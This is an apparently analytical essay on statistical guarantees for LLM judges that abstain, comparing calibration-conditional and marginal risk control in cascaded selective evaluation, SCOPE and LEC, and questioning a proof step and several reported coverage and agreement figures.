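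Requiring every judge to meet α on its own also reduces coverage. Within a single judge, verdicts with a low error rate can offset verdicts with a higher one, but the algorithm does not allow this between judges. Suppose one judge decides 400,000 pairs with 4% errors and the next could decide 100,000 more with 13% errors. Together they would be wrong on 5.8% of 500,000 pairs, well within a 10% limit. But the second judge exceeds the limit on its own, so its 100,000 pairs stay undecided.

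This requirement is hardest for the later judges to meet. The earlier judges have already decided the items that were easy for them, so the strongest and most expensive judge is left with the difficult ones. At least 90% of its accepted verdicts on those items must be correct, and the easy items it could also have judged correctly don't count toward that figure.

In return for the lost coverage, the user can rely on each judge's verdicts separately, not just on those of the cascade as a whole. This is useful if, say, one judge ends up deciding most of the pairs on a particular subject. A user who only needs an overall agreement rate gives up a lot of coverage for a guarantee she doesn't need.

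### Counting the allowed errors

The summarization experiment of Jung and colleagues can be used to estimate the loss from testing each judge separately. They calibrated three judges with 500 labels and α = δ = 0.10, and the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of the items on average, which corresponds to about 278 accepted labels. The next table divides these labels among the judges by their reported shares of the verdicts and gives the largest number of errors that passes the exact test.

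| Test | Share of verdicts | Accepted labels | Errors allowed at δ = 0.10 | Errors allowed at δ/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 28.3% | 79 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 28.2% | 78 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 43.5% | 121 | 7 | 5 |
| Total of the three separate tests | 100% | 278 | 15 | 9 |
| One pooled test | 100% | 278 | 20 | 18 |

The algorithm tests each of the three judges separately at δ/3, which allows nine errors in total. A single test of the whole cascade at the full δ would allow 20. These counts are only illustrative, because the shares are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data and individual runs will have divided the labels differently.

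Splitting δ lowers the error allowance more when the labels are also split. Dividing δ by three lowers the pooled test's allowance by two errors, from 20 to 18. It lowers the combined allowance of three separate tests by six, from 15 to nine, because each small test loses two.

With 79 labels and two allowed errors, Mistral-7B has an even chance of passing if its true error rate on the verdicts it gives is about 3.4%. For GPT-4-turbo, that rate is about 4.7%. In the pooled test, the cascade as a whole would have an even chance at 7.4% (all three rates are calculated), which would let it accept many more items.

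A pooled test would be valid if the user fixed the order of the threshold combinations in advance. For example, she could use unlabeled items to find the three thresholds at which each judge decides the most confident 10% of the items that reach it, then 12%, and so on. She would run the cascade on the labeled items at each setting in turn, count all the errors together, and stop at the first setting that fails the test. The argument about λ_b also applies here, because it only requires that the order not depend on the calibration labels. But a poor order, such as one that loosens a weak judge as fast as a strong one, can stop the sequence early.

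The separate tests become much more restrictive when the user asks for 95% agreement. At δ/3, each judge then needs at least 67 accepted labels even if it makes no errors. Jung and colleagues report the average share of all items each judge handled at this target. These shares correspond to about 73 labels for Mistral-7B, 35 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 37 for GPT-4-turbo. If the runs followed the published algorithm, the two stronger judges each contributed verdicts in at most slightly more than half of the runs and certified nothing in the rest.

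## How the result changes from one calibration sample to the next

Two teams that calibrate the same judge, each with its own 500 labels, will usually get different thresholds. One may certify 45% of its items and the other only 25%, because the first team's sample happened to contain fewer of the judge's mistakes. Calibration methods differ in how often a sample with unusually few mistakes leads to a threshold that breaks the risk limit.

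### What each guarantee promises

A calibration-conditional guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that yield a bad threshold to δ. A marginal guarantee has no δ and promises only that

P( f(x) ≠ y | the judge accepts x ) ≤ α,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new item x. This is an average over calibration sets in which sets with higher coverage count for more. A rule that gives a risk of 5% on half of all calibration sets and 15% on the other half meets a 10% limit, provided coverage is the same in both halves. But a user has only one calibration set, and she can't tell which half it belongs to.

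A marginal guarantee is useful to a company that recalibrates every week with fresh labels, since good and bad weeks roughly cancel out. It is much less useful to a team that calibrates once and then judges a million pairs.

### How far a single run strays from the average

Split conformal prediction, a widely used method with a marginal guarantee, has an exact formula for this variation. The model returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining, and the method makes the sets just large enough to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The conformal literature calls this 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of items a judge decides.

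The user scores each of n labeled examples by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, then takes the k-th smallest score as the cutoff, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. For a new item, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. If no two scores are equal, the share of new items whose set contains the right answer follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution over calibration sets, whatever the model or the data. Vovk described this distribution in 2012, and Angelopoulos and Bates explain it in their introduction to conformal prediction. The table gives calculated values for a 90% target.

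| Labels n | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Sets that fall short of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 86.4% to 93.3% | 47% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.7% to 92.1% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |

The average result is on target at every calibration set size, but nearly half of users miss the target because results vary from one calibration sample to the next. Labeling more examples makes the misses smaller but not less frequent.

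An abstaining judge's observed error rate varies more from sample to sample than that of a judge that answers every item, because only the labels on accepted items count. If half of 500 items score above the threshold, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.3.

### The spread of certified coverage

Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, chance differences between calibration samples mostly affect coverage. With 500 labels and α = δ = 0.10, the example judge typically certifies 36% coverage by the normal approximation. About 180 labels lie above the corresponding threshold, where the true risk is 7.2%, so the observed error rate there has a standard deviation of √(0.072 × 0.928/180), or 1.9 percentage points.

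On the judge's risk–coverage curve, 1.9 points of risk correspond to about 10 points of coverage. The actual effect is larger because the margin shrinks as coverage rises. Near 36% coverage, risk alone rises by 0.20 points for each point of coverage, but risk plus margin rises by only 0.16. One standard deviation of luck in the calibration sample therefore moves certified coverage by about 12 points.

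Solving for the threshold directly gives 47% coverage for a team whose labels are one standard deviation luckier than average and 22% for an equally unlucky team. On a million pairs, the unlucky team sends 250,000 more to people than the lucky team does, with the same judge and labeling budget. With 2,000 labels, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 5 percentage points.

These figures leave out the search for a threshold, which adds some calibration sets that certify nothing.

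A team can't tell from its own result whether its calibration sample was lucky. A certified coverage of 22% could come from this judge with an unlucky sample or from a worse judge with a typical one. Published results from a single calibration set have the same problem, so a difference of ten points between two methods could easily be noise.

### SCOPE and its one-error margin

*SCOPE*, which Badshah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines a marginal guarantee with a new confidence score. Many judges favor whichever response they see first, so the score uses both orders. The judge reads the pair once in each order, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives to response A. It then computes the entropy of the average p,

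s(x) = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Here a low score means high confidence, so the judge accepts items at or below the threshold. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65 and the entropy is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the judge probably abstains.

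Badshah and colleagues found that this score ranked verdicts better than simulated annotators in all six of their comparisons. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of human-labeled comparisons of chatbot answers, the score's AUROC was 0.78, against 0.60 for simulated annotators. The score also takes two calls to the judge instead of five, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

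To set the threshold, the method keeps a running total over the accepted labels. Each correct verdict contributes −α and each wrong one 1 − α. With S = 1 for an accepted item and E = 1 for an error, the contribution of an item is

L = S · (E − α),

and a threshold passes if the contributions of all calibration items add up to −1 or less. The user takes the loosest threshold that passes.

With n accepted labels and k errors, the total is k − αn, so the condition is k ≤ αn − 1. The next table compares this condition with the binomial bound for α = 0.10, using calculated values throughout.

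| Accepted labels n | Errors allowed, binomial bound at δ = 0.10 | Errors allowed, sum at most −1 | Chance that a threshold with exactly 10% risk passes the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 1 | 34% |
| 38 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 45% |
| 250 | 18 | 24 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 87 | 99 | 48% |

The −1 allows for one unseen item, whose contribution is at most 0.90, but not for the chance that the calibration labels as a whole came out too favorable. The margin is therefore always one error, while under the binomial bound it grows from 7 errors at 250 labels to 13 at 1,000. The sum rule can certify a threshold on only ten accepted labels if all ten verdicts are right, which happens 35% of the time for a judge with a true error rate of 10%.

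For the example judge with 500 labels, the two rules compare as follows, by the normal approximation.

| | Binomial bound, δ = 0.10 | Sum at most −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical coverage | 36% | 48% |
| Coverage within one standard deviation | 22% to 47% | 38% to 58% |
| True risk within one standard deviation | 4% to 9% | 8% to 12% |
| Calibration sets with true risk above 10% | at most 10% | about half |

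The sum rule recovers almost all of the coverage loss. On a million pairs it saves people about 120,000 reviews, but there is about a 50% chance that the accepted verdicts exceed the error limit. The obvious method, keeping the observed error rate below α, has nearly the same flaw because it differs from the sum rule by only one error.

### Reported coverage and its spread

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as judges. They took 2,000 labeled pairs from each benchmark, calibrated on a random half, measured coverage and risk on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. At α = 0.10, average coverage ranged from 24.6% to 54.3% on MT-Bench and from 43.0% to 58.3% on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots. Average risk ranged from 9.7% to 9.9%.

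*SCOPE* reports accepting up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a baseline that only keeps the observed error rate within α. The −1 in the sum rule can't be the reason, because any threshold that passes the sum rule also passes the baseline's looser test. The gain comes from the confidence score, since the baseline used plain probabilities. The choice of score also affects the comparison with the method of Jung and colleagues, which covered 17% to 23% on MT-Bench. *SCOPE* ran that method with a vote among five simulated annotators, which can take only three values, so a threshold has to accept or reject whole blocks of items at once.

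Because the sum rule has almost no margin, its average coverage is a fair estimate of a judge's ideal coverage. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge, reached 54.3% coverage on MT-Bench at α = 0.10, close to the example judge's 50%. At α = 0.05 it reached only 7.2%, and a bigger calibration set could hardly raise that.

The same results give a rough estimate of how much coverage a real judge would lose under a calibration-conditional guarantee. The 70B model's coverage was 7.2%, 54.3% and 79.0% at risk limits of 5%, 10% and 15%, so the slope of its risk–coverage curve is between about 0.11 and 0.20 near the 10% limit. With 500 labels and δ = 0.10, the margin would be 2.3 points, and the slope formula gives a coverage loss of roughly 12 to 22 points (calculated).

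Badshah and colleagues report standard deviations for some judges, including Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging. JudgeBench contains hard reasoning and coding problems, and PKU-SafeRLHF contrasts safe with harmful responses.

| Judge and benchmark | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, JudgeBench | 2.3% ± 4.1 | 5.2% ± 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.9% ± 4.9 | 9.5% ± 3.9 |
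| Qwen2.5-14B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 20.0% ± 3.6 | 9.4% ± 3.1 |
| Skywork-Critic, MT-Bench | 38.0% ± 6.4 | 9.8% ± 2.3 |
| Skywork-Critic, Chatbot Arena | 39.5% ± 5.0 | 9.8% ± 2.1 |

Part of this spread comes from the test half, which is also a finite sample. On MT-Bench, Skywork-Critic accepts about 380 pairs in each half, so chance alone moves the error rate measured on either half by 1.5 points. The chance variation in both halves combined is 2.2 points, close to the reported 2.3. Without the noise from the test half, the true risk varies by about 1.6 points from one calibration set to the next. If the variation is roughly normal, about 45% of calibration sets produce a true risk above 10%.

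For Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true risk averages 9.5%, but the same calculation puts it above 10% in about 43% of calibration sets and above 12% in about 18%. A user who draws one of those sets is exposed to the higher risk even though the average looks safe.

Badshah and colleagues also varied the number of labels and concluded that 200 are enough for coverage close to the maximum. On MT-Bench, the 70B judge's coverage averaged 49.9% with 200 labels and 54.8% with 1,000. It averaged 36.0% even with 50 labels, although the binomial bound would usually certify nothing for a judge like this with so few. But with 200 labels, the judge accepts only about 100 of the labeled examples, and the true risk has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration samples. A user who calibrates on 200 labels could easily end up with a risk of 13%.

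### A flaw in the proof

The sum rule and its proof come from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, a paper on models that answer questions or abstain. Both proofs depend on the same step. They start from the fact that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They then claim that the expected contribution of the new item equals the expected average contribution of all n + 1 items, with the threshold λ̂ held fixed:

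E[L(new item, λ̂)] = E[ average of L(item i, λ̂) over all n + 1 items ].

This cannot be right in general, because λ̂ was fitted to n of the items and not to the new one. If the equation held, the threshold would do as well on new items, on average, as on the labels used to choose it, and no fitted rule would ever overfit. The −1 would also be unnecessary, since a total of zero on the calibration labels would already give an expected contribution of zero on the new item.

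*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) correctly states that if the new item trades places with calibration item i, the threshold also changes, to the one fitted on all the items except i. The expected contribution of the new item is therefore an average over n + 1 slightly different thresholds.

If the loss is monotone, meaning it never rises as the threshold gets stricter, a threshold fitted on n items has no higher loss than one chosen with all n + 1 items, because it is at least as strict. But the loss of an abstaining judge is not monotone, because rejecting one more item lowers the total by 0.90 if the verdict was wrong and raises it by 0.10 if it was right. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), whose argument Wang and colleagues cite, warns that without monotonicity the risk can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount.

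The theorem's result is also false as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of items at every confidence level. In 28% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, so at least one threshold passes. Whichever threshold the user gets, 12% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, so the error rate exceeds the theorem's 10% limit even when averaged over all calibration sets. Under fixed-sequence testing, the same judge would get a threshold in at most 10% of calibration sets, which is the limit set by the calibration-conditional guarantee.

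### How much the flaw matters

The excess is probably small for a judge with a useful confidence score. Angelopoulos shows that it depends on stability, or how far the threshold moves when one label is removed. Removing a label barely moves the threshold if the error rate rises clearly past α as coverage grows, but can move it a long way if the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of coverage.

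He tested this on a classifier of ImageNet photographs that can abstain, using 1,000 labels and a 90% accuracy target. Without any margin, accuracy was just below 90%. He then estimated the instability at 0.006 by resampling the labels and lowered the risk limit by that amount, which brought accuracy slightly above 90%. Learn then Test, which gives a calibration-conditional guarantee, was much more conservative in this experiment, and its results varied more.

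The correction of 0.006 is an average over all items, including rejected ones. The correction to the error rate among accepted items is 0.006 divided by the share accepted, which would be 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, at 50% coverage. Angelopoulos's stated accuracy bound leaves out this division.

Without a stability assumption, the guarantee is far weaker. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study a rule for choosing among m thresholds. For an abstaining judge at α = 0.10, their rule requires a total of at most −0.9, which makes it nearly the same as the rule in *SCOPE*. They prove that the excess over α is at most about √(log m / n), where n here counts all the calibration labels, and that no better rate holds for this rule in general.

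With 1,000 labels and 100 thresholds, their bound is 0.056. At 50% coverage, this would allow an error rate of 21% among accepted verdicts (calculated), which is too high to be useful to someone who asked for 10%. Their worst case is much worse than a typical judge, though. Their example treats the losses at different thresholds as independent, so each threshold is another chance of a low loss by luck. A judge's thresholds overlap, so their losses are not independent.

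The average risks in *SCOPE*, all at or below 10%, are consistent with a small excess. But *SCOPE* gives each random split the same weight when averaging risk, whereas the guarantee gives more weight to splits with higher coverage, which tend to have looser thresholds and more errors. The reported spreads imply that the weighted average could be as high as 10.2% for Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, compared with a plain average of 9.8%. They also imply that the weighted average for Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench would exceed 10% if the correlation between coverage and risk were above about 0.3, even though the plain average is 5.2%.

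### Both rules on the same labels

Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of guarantee, because they applied both rules to the same answers, confidence scores and labels. They used the binomial bound at δ = 0.05 to represent earlier methods such as COIN, which also certifies a question-answering model by an upper confidence bound on its error rate. They report the share of all correct answers that each rule accepted, averaged over 500 random splits. This differs from coverage, which also counts accepted wrong answers.

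| Dataset, model and risk limit | Binomial bound | Sum at most −1 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.05 | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B, α = 0.10 | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B, α = 0.10 | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B, α = 0.10 | 13.7% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-70B, α = 0.10 | 81.0% | 83.2% |

The gap ranges from about 2 to 14 points. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA at the 10% limit, the error rate among accepted answers was 9.9% under the sum rule and 8.8% under the binomial bound. The binomial bound left about one point of the allowed error unused and, as a result, accepted about a seventh fewer answers (calculated).

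These gaps appeared with about 4,000 calibration labels on TriviaQA and 5,000 on CommonsenseQA. With 500 labels the binomial margin would be about three times as wide, so the gap in coverage should be considerably larger. Wang and colleagues also searched all thresholds under the binomial bound without correcting for the search, and a corrected search would have accepted even fewer answers.

Confidence bounds lower acceptance because they are meant to keep the error rate within the limit on most single runs, not just on average. This is better described as a tradeoff than as a fundamental limitation, which is how Wang and colleagues see it. A user who only needs the error rate to stay within the limit on average has no reason to use them. A user deciding whether the average is enough would need to know how often single runs exceeded the limit under each rule, which Wang and colleagues do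 not report.

Their method also extends to two models in sequence, with one running total for both, like the pooled test of a cascade. At a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of the questions, and together with LLaMA-3.1-8B it accepted 33.9%. The larger model alone accepted 33.4%, so the main benefit of the pair was fewer calls to the larger model. But the method searches every pair of thresholds, about 25 million with 5,000 labels, so there are many more chances for a pair to pass by luck.

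### Wrong labels and labels from elsewhere

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the calibration labels are correct and come from the same source as the items to be judged. To test the first assumption, Badshah and colleagues flipped a random share of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. The 70B judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7% with 5% of the labels flipped, and to 2.2% with 10% flipped.

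If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true error rate of 10% appears to be wrong 14% of the time, and its true rate would have to be about 5.6% for it to appear wrong 10% of the time. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time. The resulting loss of coverage does not shrink with more labels, and it would affect the binomial bound in the same way.

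Human preference labels can easily be this noisy. In the data of Jung and colleagues, about one annotator in ten disagreed with the majority even on the items the judge accepted. A team that collects one label per item but wants its judge to agree with the majority could therefore lose more coverage from label noise than from the size of its calibration set. The real loss may be smaller than in the experiment, because people disagree mostly on close calls, while the experiment flipped labels at random, including those on the judge's most confident verdicts.

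Calibrating on labels from a different source is more dangerous, because a judge's risk can exceed the limit without any warning. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated four judges on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, and tested them on MT-Bench, the judges had average risks of 15.7% to 19.3% against a limit of 10%. Calibrating on MT-Bench and testing on RewardBench gave risks of 3.5% to 5.3%, which met the limit but left coverage lower than the limit allowed.

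## Coverage reported for cascaded selective evaluation

Jung and colleagues report how much coverage their cascade reached under its calibration-conditional guarantee. The judges were, in order, Mistral-7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, so the results describe models from 2023 and 2024. The calibration sets had 500 labeled pairs, or 392 for the smaller Auto-J benchmark, and δ was 0.10. The results are averages over 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test pairs.

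The table gives their main results. The last two columns are for GPT-4-turbo alone, using the loosest threshold that kept the observed error rate within the limit, with no safety margin.

| Dataset and target agreement | Cascade coverage | Cascade success rate | GPT-4 coverage, no margin | GPT-4 success rate, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
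| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The targets differ because the datasets differ in difficulty. On Auto-J the human label can also be a tie, and GPT-4 agreed with it only 63.2% of the time when it judged every pair. A target of 80% is about 17 points above that level of agreement, but only about two points above GPT-4's agreement without abstaining on ChatArena.

### Coverage at other targets

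Jung and colleagues also measured coverage over a range of targets. The ChatArena column for unseen models comes from a separate test, in which no chatbot's answers appeared in both the calibration pairs and the test pairs.

| Target agreement | TL;DR | ChatArena | ChatArena, unseen models | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | | | | 87.4% |
| 65% | | | | 74.5% |
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 60.8% |
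| 75% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 72.1% | 42.6% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% | 55.4% | |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% | 31.8% | |
| 95% | 28.9% | | | |

The paper's abstract highlights 79.1% coverage on ChatArena at the 80% agreement target. At a 90% target on the same data, coverage is 48.1%, so more than half of the pairs still need another judge.

The test with unseen models matters because teams often calibrate on answers from existing chatbots and then judge new ones. The success rate stayed between 90.7% and 92.5% for targets from 75% to 90%. Coverage was 7 to 9 points lower than in the ordinary test at the three lower targets and 16 points lower at 90%. At the 90% target, the drop removes a third of the verdicts, although Jung and colleagues call the loss of coverage small.

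The guarantee does not apply to this test because the calibration pairs and test pairs come from different sources. The good success rate was observed on one dataset with a fairly mild change, from some chatbots to others on the same platform. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on one benchmark and tested on a harder one, the error rate rose far above the limit.

### Which judges gave the verdicts

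The cascade is appealing largely because cheap judges give most of the verdicts. At the 80% target on ChatArena, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo gave 88.1% of the verdicts. At the 85% target they still gave 82.5%, although GPT-3.5-turbo judged many pairs that Mistral-7B had judged at the lower target.

On TL;DR, raising the target from 90% to 95% cut GPT-4-turbo's share of all items from 24.2% to 7.4%, while Mistral-7B's share fell only from 15.8% to 14.5%. The larger drop for GPT-4-turbo is plausible because, as the last judge, it has only the leftover, harder items to calibrate on.

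Jung and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral-8×7B, a cheaper open model. At the 80% target on ChatArena, using a single prompt per judge, the weaker cascade covered 68.3% of the pairs at 12.6% of the cost of running GPT-4 on every pair. The cascade with GPT-4 covered 77.6% at 21.5% of that cost.

The weaker cascade costs more than it saves if people review the pairs it leaves undecided. On a million pairs, it leaves 93,000 more undecided. At one minute each and the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid their annotators, reviewing those would cost about $23,000. The weaker cascade saves about 9% of the cost of judging a million pairs with the strongest model, or roughly $1,100 at the GPT-6 price of $12 per 1,000 judgments (calculated).

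Using several simulated annotators per judge had a smaller effect on coverage. At the 85% target, coverage rose from 60.9% with one annotator to 63.2% with five, while the cost rose from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of a single GPT-4 pass over the data. The full method with five annotators was therefore cheaper than GPT-4 only if GPT-4 ran at least three times per pair.

### The comparison with GPT-4 alone

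As with the sum rule in *SCOPE*, average coverage without a safety margin is a rough estimate of the ideal coverage. By that estimate, certification seems to reduce coverage very little. The cascade's coverage is 2.0 points lower than that of GPT-4 alone on TL;DR, 2.3 points higher on ChatArena and 0.3 points lower on Auto-J.

But the two systems differ in more than the safety margin. The cascade can use three judges, and one of them may be confident about a pair when the others are not. Coverage loss is defined with the judge and confidence score held fixed. Measuring it would require results for either GPT-4 alone with a certified threshold or the cascade with thresholds that had no margin, and Jung and colleagues report neither.

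*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* reports that, in a 2026 experiment on TL;DR summaries, cascades of three judges covered 77% to 81% of the items, compared with 64% to 70% for the strongest judge alone. The judges had to choose among ten candidates at a target of 81%, so the gain may not carry over to pairs. If the cascade of Jung and colleagues also gained ten points, certification would reduce coverage by about 12 points on TL;DR, 8 on ChatArena and 10 on Auto-J.

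There is also a problem with the figures for thresholds without a margin. Such a threshold can't give less coverage than a certified one for the same judge, score and labels. Whenever the binomial upper bound is within the limit, the observed error rate is within it too. Mistral-7B comes first in the cascade and sees every item, so it should cover at least as much without a margin as it does in the cascade. In the reported results it covers much less:

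| Dataset and target | Mistral-7B alone, no margin | Items Mistral-7B decides in the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 5.6% | 15.8% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 12.1% | 21.0% |

The simplest explanation is that the runs without a margin used a different confidence score, probably the model's plain probability for its own answer. Jung and colleagues do not state which score these runs used. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, Mistral-7B's plain probability had an AUROC of 0.457, so wrong verdicts tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Using simulated annotators raised the AUROC to 0.632.

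If that explanation is right, the GPT-4 figures without a margin are also too low to serve as the ideal coverage for simulated annotators. The gap should be smaller than for Mistral-7B because GPT-4's plain probabilities were better, with an AUROC of 0.731 on TL;DR compared with 0.755 for simulated annotators. Using these figures as the ideal would still understate the coverage lost to certification.

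### A margin smaller than the test requires

With a few hundred accepted labels, the binomial test should certify only thresholds at which the judges clearly exceed the target, but on average the cascade barely exceeded it.

The next table shows the results of applying the published algorithm, which tests each judge separately at δ/3, to the three judges' reported average shares. The expected agreement is calculated from the error rate at which each judge would have a 50% chance of passing its test.

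| Dataset and target | Accepted labels | Errors allowed in total | Expected agreement | Reported mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 278 | 9 | about 96% | 90.9% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 316 | 26 | about 91% | 86.2% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 166 | 15 | about 90% | 82.1% |

For ChatArena, another table in the paper gives 85.8% for what appears to be the same setting, which would make the gap slightly larger.

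On TL;DR, 90.9% agreement corresponds to about 25 errors among 278 verdicts, and the separate tests allow nine. The exact split of labels between the judges hardly matters, because even a single judge that decided all 500 calibration items could make at most 37 errors (7.4%) and still pass at δ/3, which is below the average error rate of 9.1% on the test pairs.

The ChatArena results at lower targets are simpler to check. At the 70% target, Mistral-7B decided every pair and agreed with the human label on 73.3% of them. At the 75% target, it decided 93.8% of pairs. At that coverage, the test at δ/3 allows 99 errors on about 469 accepted labels, so Mistral-7B would have to agree with at least 78.9% of them. Even if every verdict it withheld had been wrong, its agreement on the rest would have been only 78.1% (calculated), so a typical run of the published algorithm could not have certified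 the threshold that gave this coverage.

The reported success rates are also lower than the algorithm should produce. δ = 0.10 is an upper limit on the failure rate, yet Jung and colleagues describe a success rate just over 90% as what one would expect from it. The cascade fails only if its overall error rate exceeds α, which is less likely than one judge exceeding it. If the true error rate were typically around 4% on TL;DR, almost no run would have an error rate above 10%.

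A rule based on a lower confidence bound normally chooses stricter thresholds when it has few labels. Li and colleagues used such a rule to set the threshold for JEV, their cheap judge, from 100 labeled pairs on each of two new workloads. From seven candidates between 0.5 and 0.99, the rule chose 0.95 for one workload and 0.99 for the other. The small sample was probably not the only reason, because JEV was also 12.5 and 17 points less accurate than GPT-6 on those pairs.

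### Agreement that varies too little

The version of the paper that Jung and colleagues submitted for review includes the lowest and highest agreement among the 1,000 runs:

| Dataset and target | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 83.3% |

These ranges are three to four points wide. With 278 accepted labels and an error rate of 9.1%, the observed error rate on TL;DR has a standard deviation of 1.7 points across calibration sets. The true error rate should vary by about as much. Over 1,000 runs, variation of this kind would produce ranges of about 11 points on TL;DR, 13 on ChatArena and 19 on Auto-J.

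A coarse list of candidate thresholds could narrow the range, because many calibration sets would then lead to the same threshold. It would not explain the small margin, because a user with fewer thresholds to choose from must usually use a stricter one than she could otherwise certify, which should increase agreement.

On ChatArena at the 70% target, the reported range does match the calculation. The cascade decided every pair there, so only the choice of test pairs could change the result. If each run tested the roughly 4,700 pairs left after calibration, chance should produce a range of about 1.3 points, and the reported range is 1.4 points (72.7% to 74.1%). The reported ranges are therefore probably the lowest and highest results from individual runs, at least for that target.

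The comparison of stronger and weaker cascades has a similar problem. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with the human label on 77.8% of pairs on average and reached 80% in 13.9% of runs. That would require a standard deviation of about 2 points, which implies test sets of only about 420 pairs. The cascades in the same comparison averaged 80.2% and 80.3% and reached 80% in more than 90% of runs. If their results were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation would be only about 0.2 points, and test sets of the same size could hardly produce both standard deviations.

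For unseen models at the 90% target, mean agreement was 90.1% and the success rate was 90.7%. The same calculation implies an even smaller standard deviation here, about a tenth of a point.

Another figure, a 42.0% success rate on TL;DR, looks like a simple error. Jung and colleagues reported it for a method that treats GPT-4's confidence as exact, setting the threshold to 0.90 for a target of 90% agreement with people. The method covered 89.6% of TL;DR items, but GPT-4 agreed with people on fewer than 80% of all the items. Even if it had abstained only on items it would have gotten wrong, its agreement on the rest would be below 89.3% (calculated), which misses the target. The same method succeeded in 0.1% of runs on ChatArena and 2.4% on Auto-J, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely.

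### Possible explanations

The mismatch concerns only the experiments and doesn't show that the guarantee is wrong. The proof for the cascade holds up apart from small gaps. There are several possible explanations for the mismatch, and the published descriptions are not enough to determine which is right.

The calibration sets may have been larger than stated, or the experiments may have used a less strict test than the published algorithm. A single test of the whole cascade at the full δ would give margins like the reported ones with about 3,300 labels on TL;DR, 2,300 on ChatArena and 1,400 on Auto-J (calculated). It would also give success rates close to 90%. This explanation fits the main results best, including the range on TL;DR, but it contradicts the stated 500 and 392 labels and would imply wider ranges on ChatArena and Auto-J than those reported.

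Thresholds set without any margin would explain the small gap between target and agreement, but they would also give success rates near 50%, unlike those reported. The averages and the success rates may also come from different runs. Each figure could then be correct for its own runs, but calculations that combine them would be wrong.

The published formula rounds the number of errors up to a whole number, but this rounding is not the cause. The count is already whole, so rounding either changes nothing or, because of a small numerical inaccuracy, adds one error and makes the test stricter.

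Later work by other teams does not resolve the mismatch. Jin and colleagues ran the method with newer judges and several confidence scores. With Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B as the cascade, their own confidence score had the highest success rates, at 94.8% on AlpacaEval, 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The last two are well below 90%. Noise from a finite test set can lower a measured success rate, but it could bring the rate near 50% only if the thresholds had almost no margin.

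The rerun in *SCOPE* is also a poor guide to the coverage the method would reach with a finer confidence score. The score it used took only three values, and Badshah and colleagues note that the test could effectively accept only unanimous votes. The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, also had the highest coverage, and the 70-billion-parameter judge had the lowest.

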